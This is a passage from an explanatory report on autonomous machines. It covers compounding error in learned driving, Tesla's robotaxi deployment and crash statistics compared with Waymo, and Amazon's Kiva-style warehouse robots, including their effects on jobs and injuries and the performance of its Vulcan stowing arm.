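A network can copy drivers closely on recorded clips and still drive badly, because of what engineers call compounding error. Suppose it steers slightly wrong and the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb. Good drivers rarely drift like that, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. This makes the network more likely to make another mistake, which puts the car in a situation even less like those in the recordings.

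In 2010 the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly mistakes can compound. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each decision and T the number of decisions in a trip. If mistakes had no after-effects, the network would make about εT of them. In the worst case, the car never recovers from its first mistake, so a first mistake at decision t spoils the remaining T − t decisions, and the expected total is about εT²/2. With one mistake in 10,000 decisions, a trip of 1,000 decisions (100 seconds at ten a second) would have about 50 wrong decisions on average instead of 0.1. Real cars do much better than this because they recover from most small errors, but the formula shows why long trips are so much harder than short clips.

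The remedy is to train the network on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon tested this in 2011 with a kart-racing video game. They let their program drive, recorded what a human would have done at each point, added those answers to the training data and trained again. After 15 rounds the kart stopped falling off the track. When they trained a program only on ordinary human laps, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were so alike.

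Tesla's customers supply something similar whenever they take over from FSD. Tesla then has a recording of a situation the network's driving led to, together with a human correction. The corrections are noisy, since people also take over out of impatience or to get into a different lane, and nobody finds out what the car would have done next.

Engineers can also create the mistakes artificially. In 2018 Waymo researchers trained a network called ChauffeurNet on 30 million examples of human driving, and found that plain copying was not enough. They then altered the recordings to place the car off its path, so that it had to return, and added penalties for collisions. Tesla now uses a learned simulator that generates the video the cameras would record if the car steered differently, so the driving network can make mistakes and be trained to recover from them without hurting anyone. The simulator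 was also trained on recordings, so it is likely to be least accurate for events that the fleet has seldom recorded.

### The computer in the car

Tesla can train a network for weeks in a data centre, but the car has to run it many times a second on a small computer. Memory speed is one limit. A network with 10 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 10 gigabytes. If the computer has to read every weight for each decision, making 20 decisions a second requires moving 200 gigabytes a second. A computer with slower memory needs a smaller network or has to make fewer decisions a second. Companies often train a large network first and then train a smaller one to copy it. The smaller network needs less computing power to run but can lose some of the larger one's skill.

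This limit has already divided Tesla's fleet. About 4 million cars have the company's older computer, Hardware 3. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk said at the December 2026 shareholder meeting that a hardware bug had left it with one-eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4. He had already conceded in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace it for owners who had bought FSD. His 2016 claim that Tesla's new cars had all the hardware they needed was therefore wrong, at least about the computer.

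### The dispute over cameras and lidar

The best argument for Tesla's approach is that it is cheap to extend. The company is offering its Cybercab to selected private buyers for $29,990 plus $299 a month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). That is about half the retail price of Waymo's Jaguar before Waymo adds its sensors. Tesla also doesn't need to build a detailed map before it enters a new area. Its robotaxi zone in Austin grew from about 20 square miles in June 2025 to 690 in December 2026, roughly 4.6 times the size of Waymo's, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Tesla offers FSD with a supervising driver in 17 markets, from Mexico to South Korea and Latvia.

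Musk argues that people drive with their eyes, so a car with cameras and a good enough network should be able to drive without lidar. He also says that extra sensors make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between them when they disagree. But a disagreement is useful information, because if the lidar detects something solid where the cameras show clear road, the car can slow down while it finds out which is right.

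The argument for adding lidar to cameras is that the two tend to miss different obstacles. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million, which adds four nines of reliability. The real gain is smaller because some conditions, such as heavy rain, affect both. But low sun and darkness hurt cameras far more than lidar, and a Tesla has no other kind of sensor to detect what the cameras miss. Its automatic emergency braking relies on the same cameras.

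There is some evidence that this matters in practice. *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (Condon, 2026) reports that federal investigators are examining crashes involving Tesla's driving software in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. An open investigation doesn't establish that the software was at fault, and people crash in fog too. Lidar also doesn't help when a car detects an object but misunderstands it. Waymo's cars had lidar and still drove into coned-off freeway lanes.

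Failures are also harder to trace in an end-to-end network. A mistake like the one Exponent found in Cruise's software might be spread over millions of weights. Federal investigators are looking into dozens of cases in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Tesla can retrain the network with more examples of correct driving, but it has to check that the new network hasn't become worse at something else. Elluswamy says engineers can make the network draw a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. This helps, but the picture may not show why the car acted as it did. However, Waymo could trace its school-bus and freeway failures, and its first attempts to fix them still didn't work.

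### Tesla's robotaxis in December 2026

Tesla has carried passengers without a safety monitor since 22 January 2026. By 18 October its cars had logged driverless miles in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Orlando, Tampa and Miami, and it listed San Antonio and Jacksonville among the cities coming soon, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). In mid-November Amar Ujala counted eight cities in Texas and Florida, which would match if San Antonio and Jacksonville had opened by then. Tesla's driverless cars still did not use highways in early December, though Musk said that would change soon.

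In California, Tesla carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area with a human driver in every car, so the state classes it as a chauffeured service (Teslarati, *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California*, 2026). Unlike Waymo, Tesla has no permit for paid driverless rides in the state.

Texas publishes a register of the driverless vehicles each company may run. Tesla had 42 vehicles on it in late May and 1,507 on 17 November, when Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. By 26 November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in the state, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026).

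Mileage is a better guide to the size of the service. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Musk declared victory after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's during one week in October, but that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally. On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that Tesla didn't say whether this included supervised driving. The counter on Tesla's website showed 3.6 million driverless miles on 25 October, after rising by about half a million in a week. To reach 10 million by 2 December, the cars would have had to average nearly 1.2 million a week. That is possible if more cars ran longer hours, but nobody outside Tesla can confirm it.

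The Cybercab's legal position is still unsettled. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification on 4 September, the day after the car's launch. The agency wants to know whether Tesla simply decided that some of the standards don't apply to automated vehicles, according to *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* (Abraham, 2026).

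### How often the robotaxis crash

Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA up to September 2026, 24 of them with no safety monitor aboard, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company. The cars without a monitor had driven nearly 2 million miles, so they had about one reported crash every 83,000 miles.

How much worse that is than human driving depends on which human crashes are counted. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), which examined an earlier set of Tesla crashes, gives one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles for the average American driver, or about one every 200,000 miles including unreported crashes. By these figures, Tesla's driverless cars crash between 2.4 and six times as often as people.

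Neither comparison is fair, because Tesla has to report minor bumps that a human driver would soon forget. Across all 43 reports, the median speed before a crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026). In one case, a pickup truck rear-ended a Cybercab stopped in traffic.

Crashes per driverless mile appear to have fallen, although Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than mileage. There were nine driverless crashes from May to July and 15 in August and September. However, the cars had driven only a little over 380,000 miles by 22 July, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026), and most of the nearly 2 million came after that. That works out to roughly one crash every 50,000 miles up to the end of July and one every 100,000 afterwards.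 With so few crashes, the improvement could be chance.

Injuries are a better test because they matter more and people report them more consistently. Tesla claims no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October, and estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. But Tesla counts an injury only if its own car made the first contact, which excludes a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. The claim is also hard to reconcile with a federal report from September about a Tesla robotaxi that hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. One passenger said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

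Two injury crashes would still be a good result compared with the nine expected of human drivers, if Tesla's human estimate covers the same kinds of crash on similar streets. But Waymo's cars, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, would also have had about two over that distance. Tesla's driverless record is therefore too short to show which company's cars are safer.

Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars, whereas Waymo's only advise Waymo's cars. A remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes, usually because the car had got stuck. One drove a Model Y into a dumpster in an Austin alley at about 1 mph, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026). Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators take over, so outsiders can't tell how much of the driving record is due to the software.

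### Why billions of supervised miles don't settle it

Tesla has far more data on FSD with a driver watching. Over 9.48 billion miles in North America, it counted 1,579 major collisions, in which an airbag or another restraint deployed. That is one every 6 million miles, compared with Tesla's estimate of one every 660,000 miles for the American average, a ninefold difference. But many American cars are older than Teslas and lack automatic braking. Tesla says the most direct comparison is with manually driven Teslas, which have a major collision about every 2 million miles. This reduces FSD's advantage to threefold. Owners also choose when to use FSD, and may drive themselves where they expect it to perform poorly.

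These figures measure the driver and the software together. If the software alone would cause a major collision every 60,000 miles and drivers prevented 99% of them, there would be one every 6 million miles. The rate would be the same if the software alone would cause one every 600,000 miles and drivers prevented 90%. Without a driver, the first system would be about eleven times worse than Tesla's American average and the second only slightly worse. More supervised miles make the combined figure more precise, but they can't show which system Tesla has. Tesla would have to publish how often drivers step in to prevent a crash to show that.

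Supervision can also fail. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found federal records of three more fatal crashes in which Tesla reported that FSD or Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, was switched on. Redactions limit what outsiders can learn about these crashes.

### Learned driving with separate checks

Tesla's competitors now use large learned models too. In October 2024 Waymo researchers published EMMA, an end-to-end model that plans a path from camera images. They built it on Google's Gemini and admitted that it could handle only a few frames at a time, couldn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power. In December 2025 Waymo described a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) that it uses for driving, simulation and finding mistakes in past drives. Waymo can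 train this model end to end, but the model still produces a list of objects and lanes along the way. Waymo's cars also still use lidar and maps, and separate software in the car checks each path before the car follows it.

Wayve, a London company, is closer to Tesla. It has relied on end-to-end learning from the start and doesn't need detailed maps. It sells its software to carmakers, which can choose their own sensors. Nissan's 2025 prototype with Wayve's software had 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, and Nissan planned to sell the system first in a version that the driver must supervise. The chipmaker Nvidia's system for Mercedes runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional modular system that acts as a safety check. The human driver is responsible in that system too.

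Nuro, which supplies the driving system for a planned Uber robotaxi, also combines cameras, lidar and radar. It began testing without a safety driver in four Silicon Valley cities on 24 November 2026, after almost a year of supervised testing there, according to *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver* (De Boer, 2026). Uber's employees will ride first, and the companies hope to open the service to the public in early 2027.

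## Amazon's mobile robots: changing the warehouse to suit the machine

A warehouse owner can mark out the floor, fence it off and decide who goes inside, while Waymo and Tesla cars have to drive on roads as they are. This is largely why mobile robots became dependable in warehouses years before driverless cars did on streets. Amazon's design came from Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company it bought in 2012 for $775 million.

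Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, had worked at Webvan, an online grocer that spent several hundred million dollars on a few highly automated warehouses but still couldn't fill orders cheaply enough to make money. According to Xconomy's *Kiva's Robots Hit Their Stride…er, Slide*, Mountz realized that people are very good at recognizing and grabbing items, but that warehouse workers spend much of their time walking to them. He decided that people should keep grabbing the items but no longer have to walk to them.

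### One order, step by step

*Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes the original system. Stock sits in the middle of the floor on shelving units about three feet square, called pods, and workers stand at stations around the edge. The robots are low enough to drive under a pod, and each has a lift to raise it off the ground. They travel on a grid of marked positions.

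Suppose a customer orders two books.

1. Central software assigns the order to a station. It prefers one that is already handling orders for similar products, because the worker may then be able to take several items from one pod.
2. For each book, the software chooses a pod that contains it and a robot to fetch the pod. It considers the distance and how many other items on the pod the station needs.
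3. The robot plans a route with A*, a standard algorithm that first explores the positions with the lowest total of distance already covered and estimated distance left. It drives under the pod, lifts it, carries it to the station and turns it so that the correct side faces the worker.
4. A laser pointer or a light marks the right bin. The worker takes out the book, scans it and puts it in the customer's box.
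5. The robot parks the pod in any empty storage space. Pods with popular products stay near the stations, and slow sellers go to the back.

In an older automated warehouse, the same two books might need four people: two pickers in different zones, someone to feed a sorting machine and someone to pack the box. A Kiva worker does all of this from one spot, with a new side of a pod arriving every six seconds. At the office-supplies company Staples, workers using Kiva filled orders more than twice as fast as those using the old conveyors. That figure comes from the system's sellers, but Staples did buy more of it.

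Amazon also gained space, because robots don't need aisles wide enough for people. One of its executives said the newest Kiva warehouses held 50% more stock and could process an order in as little as 13 minutes, down from well over an hour (Los Angeles Times, *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers*, 2014).

### What the robots don't have to do

A driverless car must be ready for a child to run out from behind a van, but Kiva-style robots seldom encounter people because a fence keeps people off their part of the floor. If an item falls from a pod, a trained worker puts on a vest that signals to the robots and walks in to get it. Amazon says the robots slow down or go around the worker. In TTownMedia's *Amazon showcases its newest technology at Tracy center*, a site manager said the robots at a sorting centre in Tracy, California, stop completely when someone is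 right next to them.

Unknown obstacles are rare too. Wurman and colleagues call the warehouse a "controlled, known environment" and say this greatly simplified the design. When an electrician had to drive a cherry picker onto the floor of one customer's warehouse to reach the rafters, staff blocked off the area in Kiva's software, and the robots went around it while orders continued. Waymo's cars, by contrast, had to recognize closed freeway lanes from cones and signs, because Waymo doesn't control the road crews.

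The robots also don't have to handle varied objects. A pod has the same underside whether it holds socks or saucepans, so the robot lifts it the same way each time. The worker at the station handles anything soft, slippery or badly packed, although Amazon is now giving some of this work to robot arms.

Finally, a warehouse robot can nearly always stop safely. If one breaks down, the others go around it, usually with only a short delay. The system therefore doesn't need to be as reliable as a car. The company AutoStore sells a system in which robots roll across the top of a closed grid of stacked boxes. Its 170 robots at a warehouse in Torrance, California, have 99.7% uptime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How an army of rolling robots acts as Santa's little helpers* (2026). If that is the average for each robot, about half a robot is out of action at any moment, which has little effect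 on the warehouse.

Even with this level of reliability, nearly 100 people work in the Torrance warehouse. They help load clothes into the grid and pack the orders that come out.

### A million robots in traffic

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its one millionth robot and that its fleet worked in more than 300 facilities. It had reported about 520,000 robots in November 2022. The million may include robots that Amazon has since retired, and some of them carry single packages or carts instead of shelves.

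Robots inside the fences can still block one another, and their traffic gets harder to manage as fleets grow. If two robots meet in a narrow passage and each needs the other's position, neither can move until the software reroutes one of them. Kiva's engineers used rules of thumb because they thought it impractical to calculate the best plan for a whole warehouse. Orders changed all day, and people worked at unpredictable speeds.

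Amazon has since developed DeepFleet, a group of foundation models trained on records of its robots' movements. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, tested how well they predict traffic over the next 60 seconds. One measure was the share of travel time that robots lose to congestion:

(actual time − time with no interference) / actual time

If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 if robots could pass through one another, the congestion share is 20%. On seven warehouse floors left out of training, the best model got this share wrong by 3.4%, which in the example would mean predicting between 19.3% and 20.7%. The model considered only the nearest robots and objects. Its predicted paths were still nearly 9 metres off on average, so it predicted congestion much better than the path of each robot. A model nine times the size, which treated the whole floor as a picture,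 got the congestion share wrong by 187%.

Amazon says that DeepFleet will cut the fleet's travel time by 10%, but the tests in the paper don't establish this because they measure predictions, not time saved. BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines* points out that independent comparisons are scarce because Amazon is both the developer and the main customer. Even if the figure is right, customers won't get their orders 10% sooner. A worker who already has pods waiting can't pick faster when the next one arrives early, so much of the benefit may be that Amazon needs fewer robots.

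### What happened to the jobs

Amazon had about 1.576 million full- and part-time employees at the end of 2025, according to Business News This Week. That figure includes programmers and office staff, so comparing it with a million robots shows little about warehouse work.

One of Amazon's robotic warehouses in Tracy has more than 3,000 employees, up from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026). Amazon attributes the growth mainly to demand, and a new warehouse would probably add staff anyway as it filled up. People there still pack orders, load trucks and deal with stoppages. Realtid's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* says they also handle damaged and mislabelled goods. But a manager at the site estimated that one robot arm could sort as many packages as two to seven people.

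Amazon's internal plans suggest much larger effects. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on company documents it had seen, in an article that apicciano reposted as *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. Amazon's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item. Executives had also told the board that they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the US workforce, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires.

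Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected the view of one group and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It also pointed to plans to hire 250,000 people for that year's holiday season, but wouldn't say how many of the jobs were permanent. The 600,000 are future jobs that Amazon might not create, but readers of headlines about "replacing" workers could easily think it planned to dismiss that many people.

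Estimating how many jobs the robots have displaced requires knowing how many people Amazon would employ without them. Its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, had about 2,000 employees and 1,000 robots. Amazon estimated internally that the site needed a quarter fewer workers than it would have without automation. That implies it would have needed about 2,700 workers, so Amazon avoided nearly 700 jobs there even though the site's headcount rose from zero to 2,000. Applying that ratio of about two jobs for every three robots to the whole fleet would be a mistake, because a sorting arm and a shelf carrier do different amounts of work.

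The comparison is even harder to make for the whole company. Without robots, Amazon would need more people for each parcel, but its costs would be higher and it might sell fewer parcels. Some jobs may also have been lost at shops that couldn't compete with Amazon, and Amazon's headcount doesn't include those.

A clearer test will come from Amazon's warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, which had about 4,000 workers before its conversion to the newer robots. An internal analysis projected that the converted warehouse would process 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer workers, raising output per worker by up to 57%. Amazon planned to reduce the staff through attrition, not layoffs, and said that the final number could change and that some converted sites would end up with more employees.

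### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

Robots also change the work of the people who stay. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (ILR Review, 2025), Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The data cover 2016 to 2019, according to Business News This Week.

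An injury counted as severe if the employee missed work, as with a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains, often led to lighter duties but no time off. The 40% fall in severe injuries and the 77% rise in non-severe ones can't be added, because they apply to different starting numbers. Total injuries rise if a traditional warehouse has more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones, since 77% of 52 is about 40.

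According to the researchers, robots take over the heavy lifting and long walks, which prevents some severe injuries, but workers are left repeating a smaller range of movements at a faster pace. The researchers attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to this pace. Consistent with that, the increase was especially large during busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale. In online posts, workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some said they had to pick two to three times as many items an hour, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025).

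This account is plausible, but Amazon didn't choose at random which warehouses got robots, so other differences between the sites may have contributed. How severe injuries are defined could also matter. If robotic sites have more light work to offer an injured employee, the same sprain is less likely to lead to time off and count as severe.

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found that the rate of serious injuries in 2019 was 54% higher at robotic sites, according to OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. This finding is compatible with that of Burtch and colleagues, although it looks like the opposite. The coalition counts an injury as serious if it puts someone on light duty, so its figure includes many of the injuries that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe.

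Amazon says its recordable injury rate has fallen by 43% since 2019 and its lost-time injury rate by 70%, according to iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas*. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025) reports that Amazon's warehouses still had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. Neither set of figures separates robotic sites from the rest.

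### The price of a suitable building

Amazon makes its robots reliable by restricting where they work, which means paying for buildings that suit them. A five-storey robotic warehouse Amazon opened in Arlington, Washington, in 2023 cost $355 million, according to HeraldNet's *Go behind the scenes at Amazon's Arlington fulfillment center* (2024). The design can also age quickly. In 2025 Amazon was already rebuilding its Stone Mountain warehouse, which was only five years old. By autumn 2024 the robotics team had reduced the cost of its automation plan to just under $10 billion and expected it to save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027.

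The original Kiva system was much easier to install than the conveyors it replaced. Its makers said they could set up a 50-station warehouse in weeks and had installed two-station systems in a day. In one trial, at a candy warehouse, the robots moved between three rooms through the doorways. The system could be used in many existing buildings, as long as the owner marked the floor and kept people away from the robots. But the robots could do very little away from that floor, and couldn't, for example, have carried a pod across the car park.

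This trade makes sense for Amazon because it moves huge numbers of items across the same floors and controls everything that happens there. A robotaxi company can't fence off the streets to make its job much easier, because other people need to use them.

Amazon has begun to relax the restriction with Proteus, a robot that moves carts through open areas where employees walk. Like a driverless car, Proteus has to detect and avoid people. But it works indoors, at a site Amazon controls, and when it can't determine what to do, it can stop without the risk of a truck hitting it from behind at 65 miles an hour.

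## Robot arms that pick single items

Amazon's mobile robots bring shelves to workers, but people still do most of the handling. They pick (take single items out of storage) and stow (put items in). *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, reports that workers stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand. Amazon has encouraged researchers to automate picking and stowing since at least 2015, and by 2025 it had an arm that could stow almost as fast as a person.

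### Why grasping is harder than carrying

A mobile robot lifts only shelves, but an arm in the same building has to handle more than a million different products, and new ones keep arriving. Amazon's records give only a rough size and weight for each product, and often omit its shape and how easily it bends.

Many products are also hard for cameras to detect. Clear plastic lets much of the light through, and shiny wrapping reflects it in misleading directions. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that most of the sensors in a 2015 Amazon contest failed to detect a pencil cup made of black wire mesh. Two copies of the same product can look different. Some of the contest's rubber ducks came in a plastic bag and others didn't, which made a big difference to the robots' vision software.

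The items are also packed tightly. Amazon divides its fabric shelving into compartments about a foot square, each holding up to ten items on average, so an arm can hardly take one without touching others. When ordinary industrial robots hit something unexpected, they either stop or smash through it, which is why Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon, calls them "numb and dumb". An arm can also crush a light box by squeezing too hard or drop a heavy one by squeezing too gently.

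The arm also has to be fast. In March 2025, people at one Amazon warehouse stowed an average of 243 items an hour, or about one every 15 seconds. An arm that took a minute per item would stow about a quarter as many as one person, even if it never failed.

### One pick, step by step

Amazon's Vulcan system, introduced in May 2025, picks items with an arm that carries a camera and a suction cup. When a customer orders a tube of toothpaste that is in a crowded compartment, a robot of this kind works roughly as follows.

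The camera photographs the compartment. Software separates the items in the picture and identifies the toothpaste, even if a box of paper clips hides half of it. A learned network then typically scores many spots where the suction cup could attach on how likely the cup is to hold. A flat patch near the middle of the tube is good, while a crinkled edge would let air in. Some good spots are unusable because the arm can't reach them without hitting the shelf.

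Planning software then computes a path into the compartment. The arm moves quickly through open space and slows before contact. If the cup seals, the air pressure inside it falls, so a pressure sensor can detect whether the grip has worked. As the arm pulls back, Vulcan's camera checks that it has taken only the toothpaste. A second item stuck to the first would otherwise go to the wrong customer.

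If the grip fails, the robot needs to take a new picture, because the attempt may have moved the items. It can then try another spot or leave the item for a person. An arm that succeeds on 90% of attempts would pick up 99% of items within two attempts if its failures were unrelated, but a suction cup that fails to hold a slippery bag once will probably fail again. Retrying also works only if the robot detects the failure and can still reach the item.

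### The Amazon Picking Challenge, 2015 to 2017

Amazon's contests show how far behind people these machines were a decade ago. At the first, in Seattle in 2015, each robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 items from a Kiva shelf without human help. The organizers had chosen 25 products in advance, so the teams could practise with them. Robots got extra points for picking from crowded compartments and lost points for dropping, damaging or wrongly removing an item.

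The winning team, RBO from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one, a rate of 30 correct items an hour. MIT came second with seven correct items, and the third-placed team picked three. About half of the 26 teams scored no points. Together the teams picked 36 correct items out of a possible 312, and seven wrong ones.

Suction did well. Eight of the 13 teams with positive scores used it, including RBO, which put a suction tool on a single arm with a moving base. RBO had no motion-planning software and steered largely by reacting to its sensors. But some successful picks would have been unacceptable in a real warehouse. Several robots lifted a paperback by one cover and left the pages dangling, which could have damaged the book.

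The robots improved in the 2016 contest even though its shelves were more cluttered. The average picking score of the top ten teams rose by 38%, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). Team Delft, from the Netherlands, picked nine of its 12 items, the first in 30 seconds. It tied on points with the Japanese company PFN, whose robot took 67 seconds to make its first pick. Team Delft also won the stowing contest. Stowing was much easier than picking, probably because the contest shelves had more free space than those in Amazon's warehouses.

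In 2017 Amazon made the contest more realistic by including products that the teams saw only shortly before their turn. An Australian team won with Cartman, a low-cost machine that moved its gripper along straight rails instead of using a jointed arm. The robots still handled only dozens of products. Hudson and colleagues add that researchers had paid little attention to dropped and damaged goods, although these matter a great deal to a company that sells the goods.

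### Vulcan: stowing by touch

Amazon's older arms avoid much of this difficulty. Sparrow uses computer vision and suction cups to pick single products from open containers, where it can reach down from above. The newer Vulcan works in the crowded fabric shelves, and Amazon calls it the company's first robot with a sense of touch.

Amazon says Vulcan can pick and stow about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses. This figure measures Vulcan's generality, not how often it succeeds with those items or what share of customers' orders they make up.

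Hudson and colleagues provide much better evidence for the stowing half of the job. They call their machine "the stow robot", but its tool matches Amazon's description of Vulcan's tool. It holds an item between two paddles with small built-in conveyor belts and extends a thin metal plank to push other items aside.

A person checks each item for damage, removes unsuitable ones such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. Up to 32 items wait in a rack beside each robot. When a shelf arrives, cameras photograph its compartments through the elastic bands that keep items from falling out. Software estimates how much room each compartment has, including room the robot could make by pushing, and chooses an item that should fit. A hook pulls the bands aside, a plank pushes stored items over if necessary, and belts in the robot's paddles feed the new item in.

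Touch matters most when the robot pushes. Using pictures alone, the software underestimates the available space by an average of 3.6 centimetres, largely because it can't predict how far soft items will squash. After the robot has pushed on a compartment once, the average error is close to zero, but individual estimates are still often wrong by several centimetres. The robot therefore measures the gap it has made before inserting an item. If the gap is too small, it keeps hold of the item and sends it back to the rack.

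The robot has made more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse. Human observers labelled the outcomes of 100,000 recent attempts:

| Outcome | All attempts | Placed in free space | Pushed other items aside first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item not stowed, but kept for another try | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Drop, damage or other defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

Pushing items aside accounted for a fifth of the attempts but about 40% of the defects. Some items were too heavy or rigid to push. Others bent around the plank, so the robot couldn't sense where the compartment wall was.

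If the robot fails to stow an item but keeps hold of it, it loses less than 20 seconds. Dropping the item on the floor is much worse, because somebody has to pick it up and it may be broken. The robot dropped something in 3.8% of attempts. At its average speed in March 2025, each robot would drop about ten items an hour at that rate. It damaged something in 0.24% of attempts. If such robots stowed 80% of Amazon's 14 billion items a year, they would damage roughly 30 million of them.

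The elastic bands caused about a fifth of the drops. The hook failed to clear them completely in 4.8% of stows, and a band could then fling the item back out. The robot continued anyway because 60% of these attempts still worked, but Hudson and colleagues say this will have to change as Amazon installs more of the machines. Books were also a problem because their pages can catch on a neighbouring item and fold back. Both problems are common enough for engineers to work on directly. It is harder to handle the many kinds of soft and oddly shaped items that each appear rarely, and Hudson and colleagues think the robot will probably have to watch an item as it goes in, as well as feel it.

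### Choosing which risks to take

The robot could reduce its failures by attempting only easy stows, but it would then fill the shelves less densely and spend more time waiting for new ones. Hudson and colleagues treat this as a question of expected speed. Suppose the robot has stowed N items in T seconds, and its next attempt has a probability p of success. If the attempt takes t₁ seconds when it succeeds and t₀ when it fails, the expected rate afterwards is:

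p × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N/(T + t₀)

Suppose a robot has stowed 60 items in 15 minutes, a rate of 240 an hour. Given the average times and success rates from the 100,000 attempts, placing an item in free space would raise its expected rate to about 240.6 an hour. Pushing other items aside first would lower it to about 238.6, and sending the shelf away, which takes six seconds, would lower it to 238.4. By this measure, the robot should use up the free space first. After that, an average push is about as good as sending the shelf away, so it helps to know which pushes are likely to work.

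In March, the robots used fixed rules that favoured the methods with the best past success rates. In a separate test, the engineers replaced the rules with a model that had learned to predict whether each attempt would succeed and how long it would take. The robot's speed rose from 308 to 326 items an hour, but the engineers have to keep collecting training data as they change the robot.

### Working beside people

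Over all of March, the robots averaged 224 items an hour, 8% fewer than the 243 that people averaged on the same floor. The comparison slightly favours the robots, because a person had already removed the items they couldn't handle. But the robots are meant to run for more than 20 hours a day. Hudson and colleagues don't report how often someone had to clear a jam or restart a machine, which would affect how much of that time the robots could spend picking.

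One person can feed three robots, so at the March rate that person would help stow about 670 items an hour, nearly three times as many as one person stows by hand. The real saving in labour would be smaller, because other people have to retrieve dropped items, maintain the machines and stow the items the robots reject.

Amazon uses Vulcan mainly for the top rows of its shelves, about eight feet up, and the rows just above the floor. People are slowest and most likely to strain themselves there, because they need a step ladder for the top rows and have to crouch for the bottom ones. Hudson and colleagues estimate that people would stow 4.5% faster if robots filled the top rows. This division of work also makes Vulcan useful before it can handle every item, since a person is nearby to take the ones it can't.

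Amazon started with six Vulcan stowing robots in Spokane, Washington, and planned to add 30 more there before a larger installation in Germany, according to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon would install more in both countries in 2026, before a worldwide rollout. In June 2026 Amazon presented Vulcan as a robot for picking at its warehouse in Hamburg, according to FashionUnited's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robots*. That report says that Proteus, Amazon's cart-moving robot, worked at 25 American sites. Neither it nor Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push* (Davey) gives a similar count for Vulcan, so it is unclear how far the rollout has got.

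### Blue Jay: dropped within months

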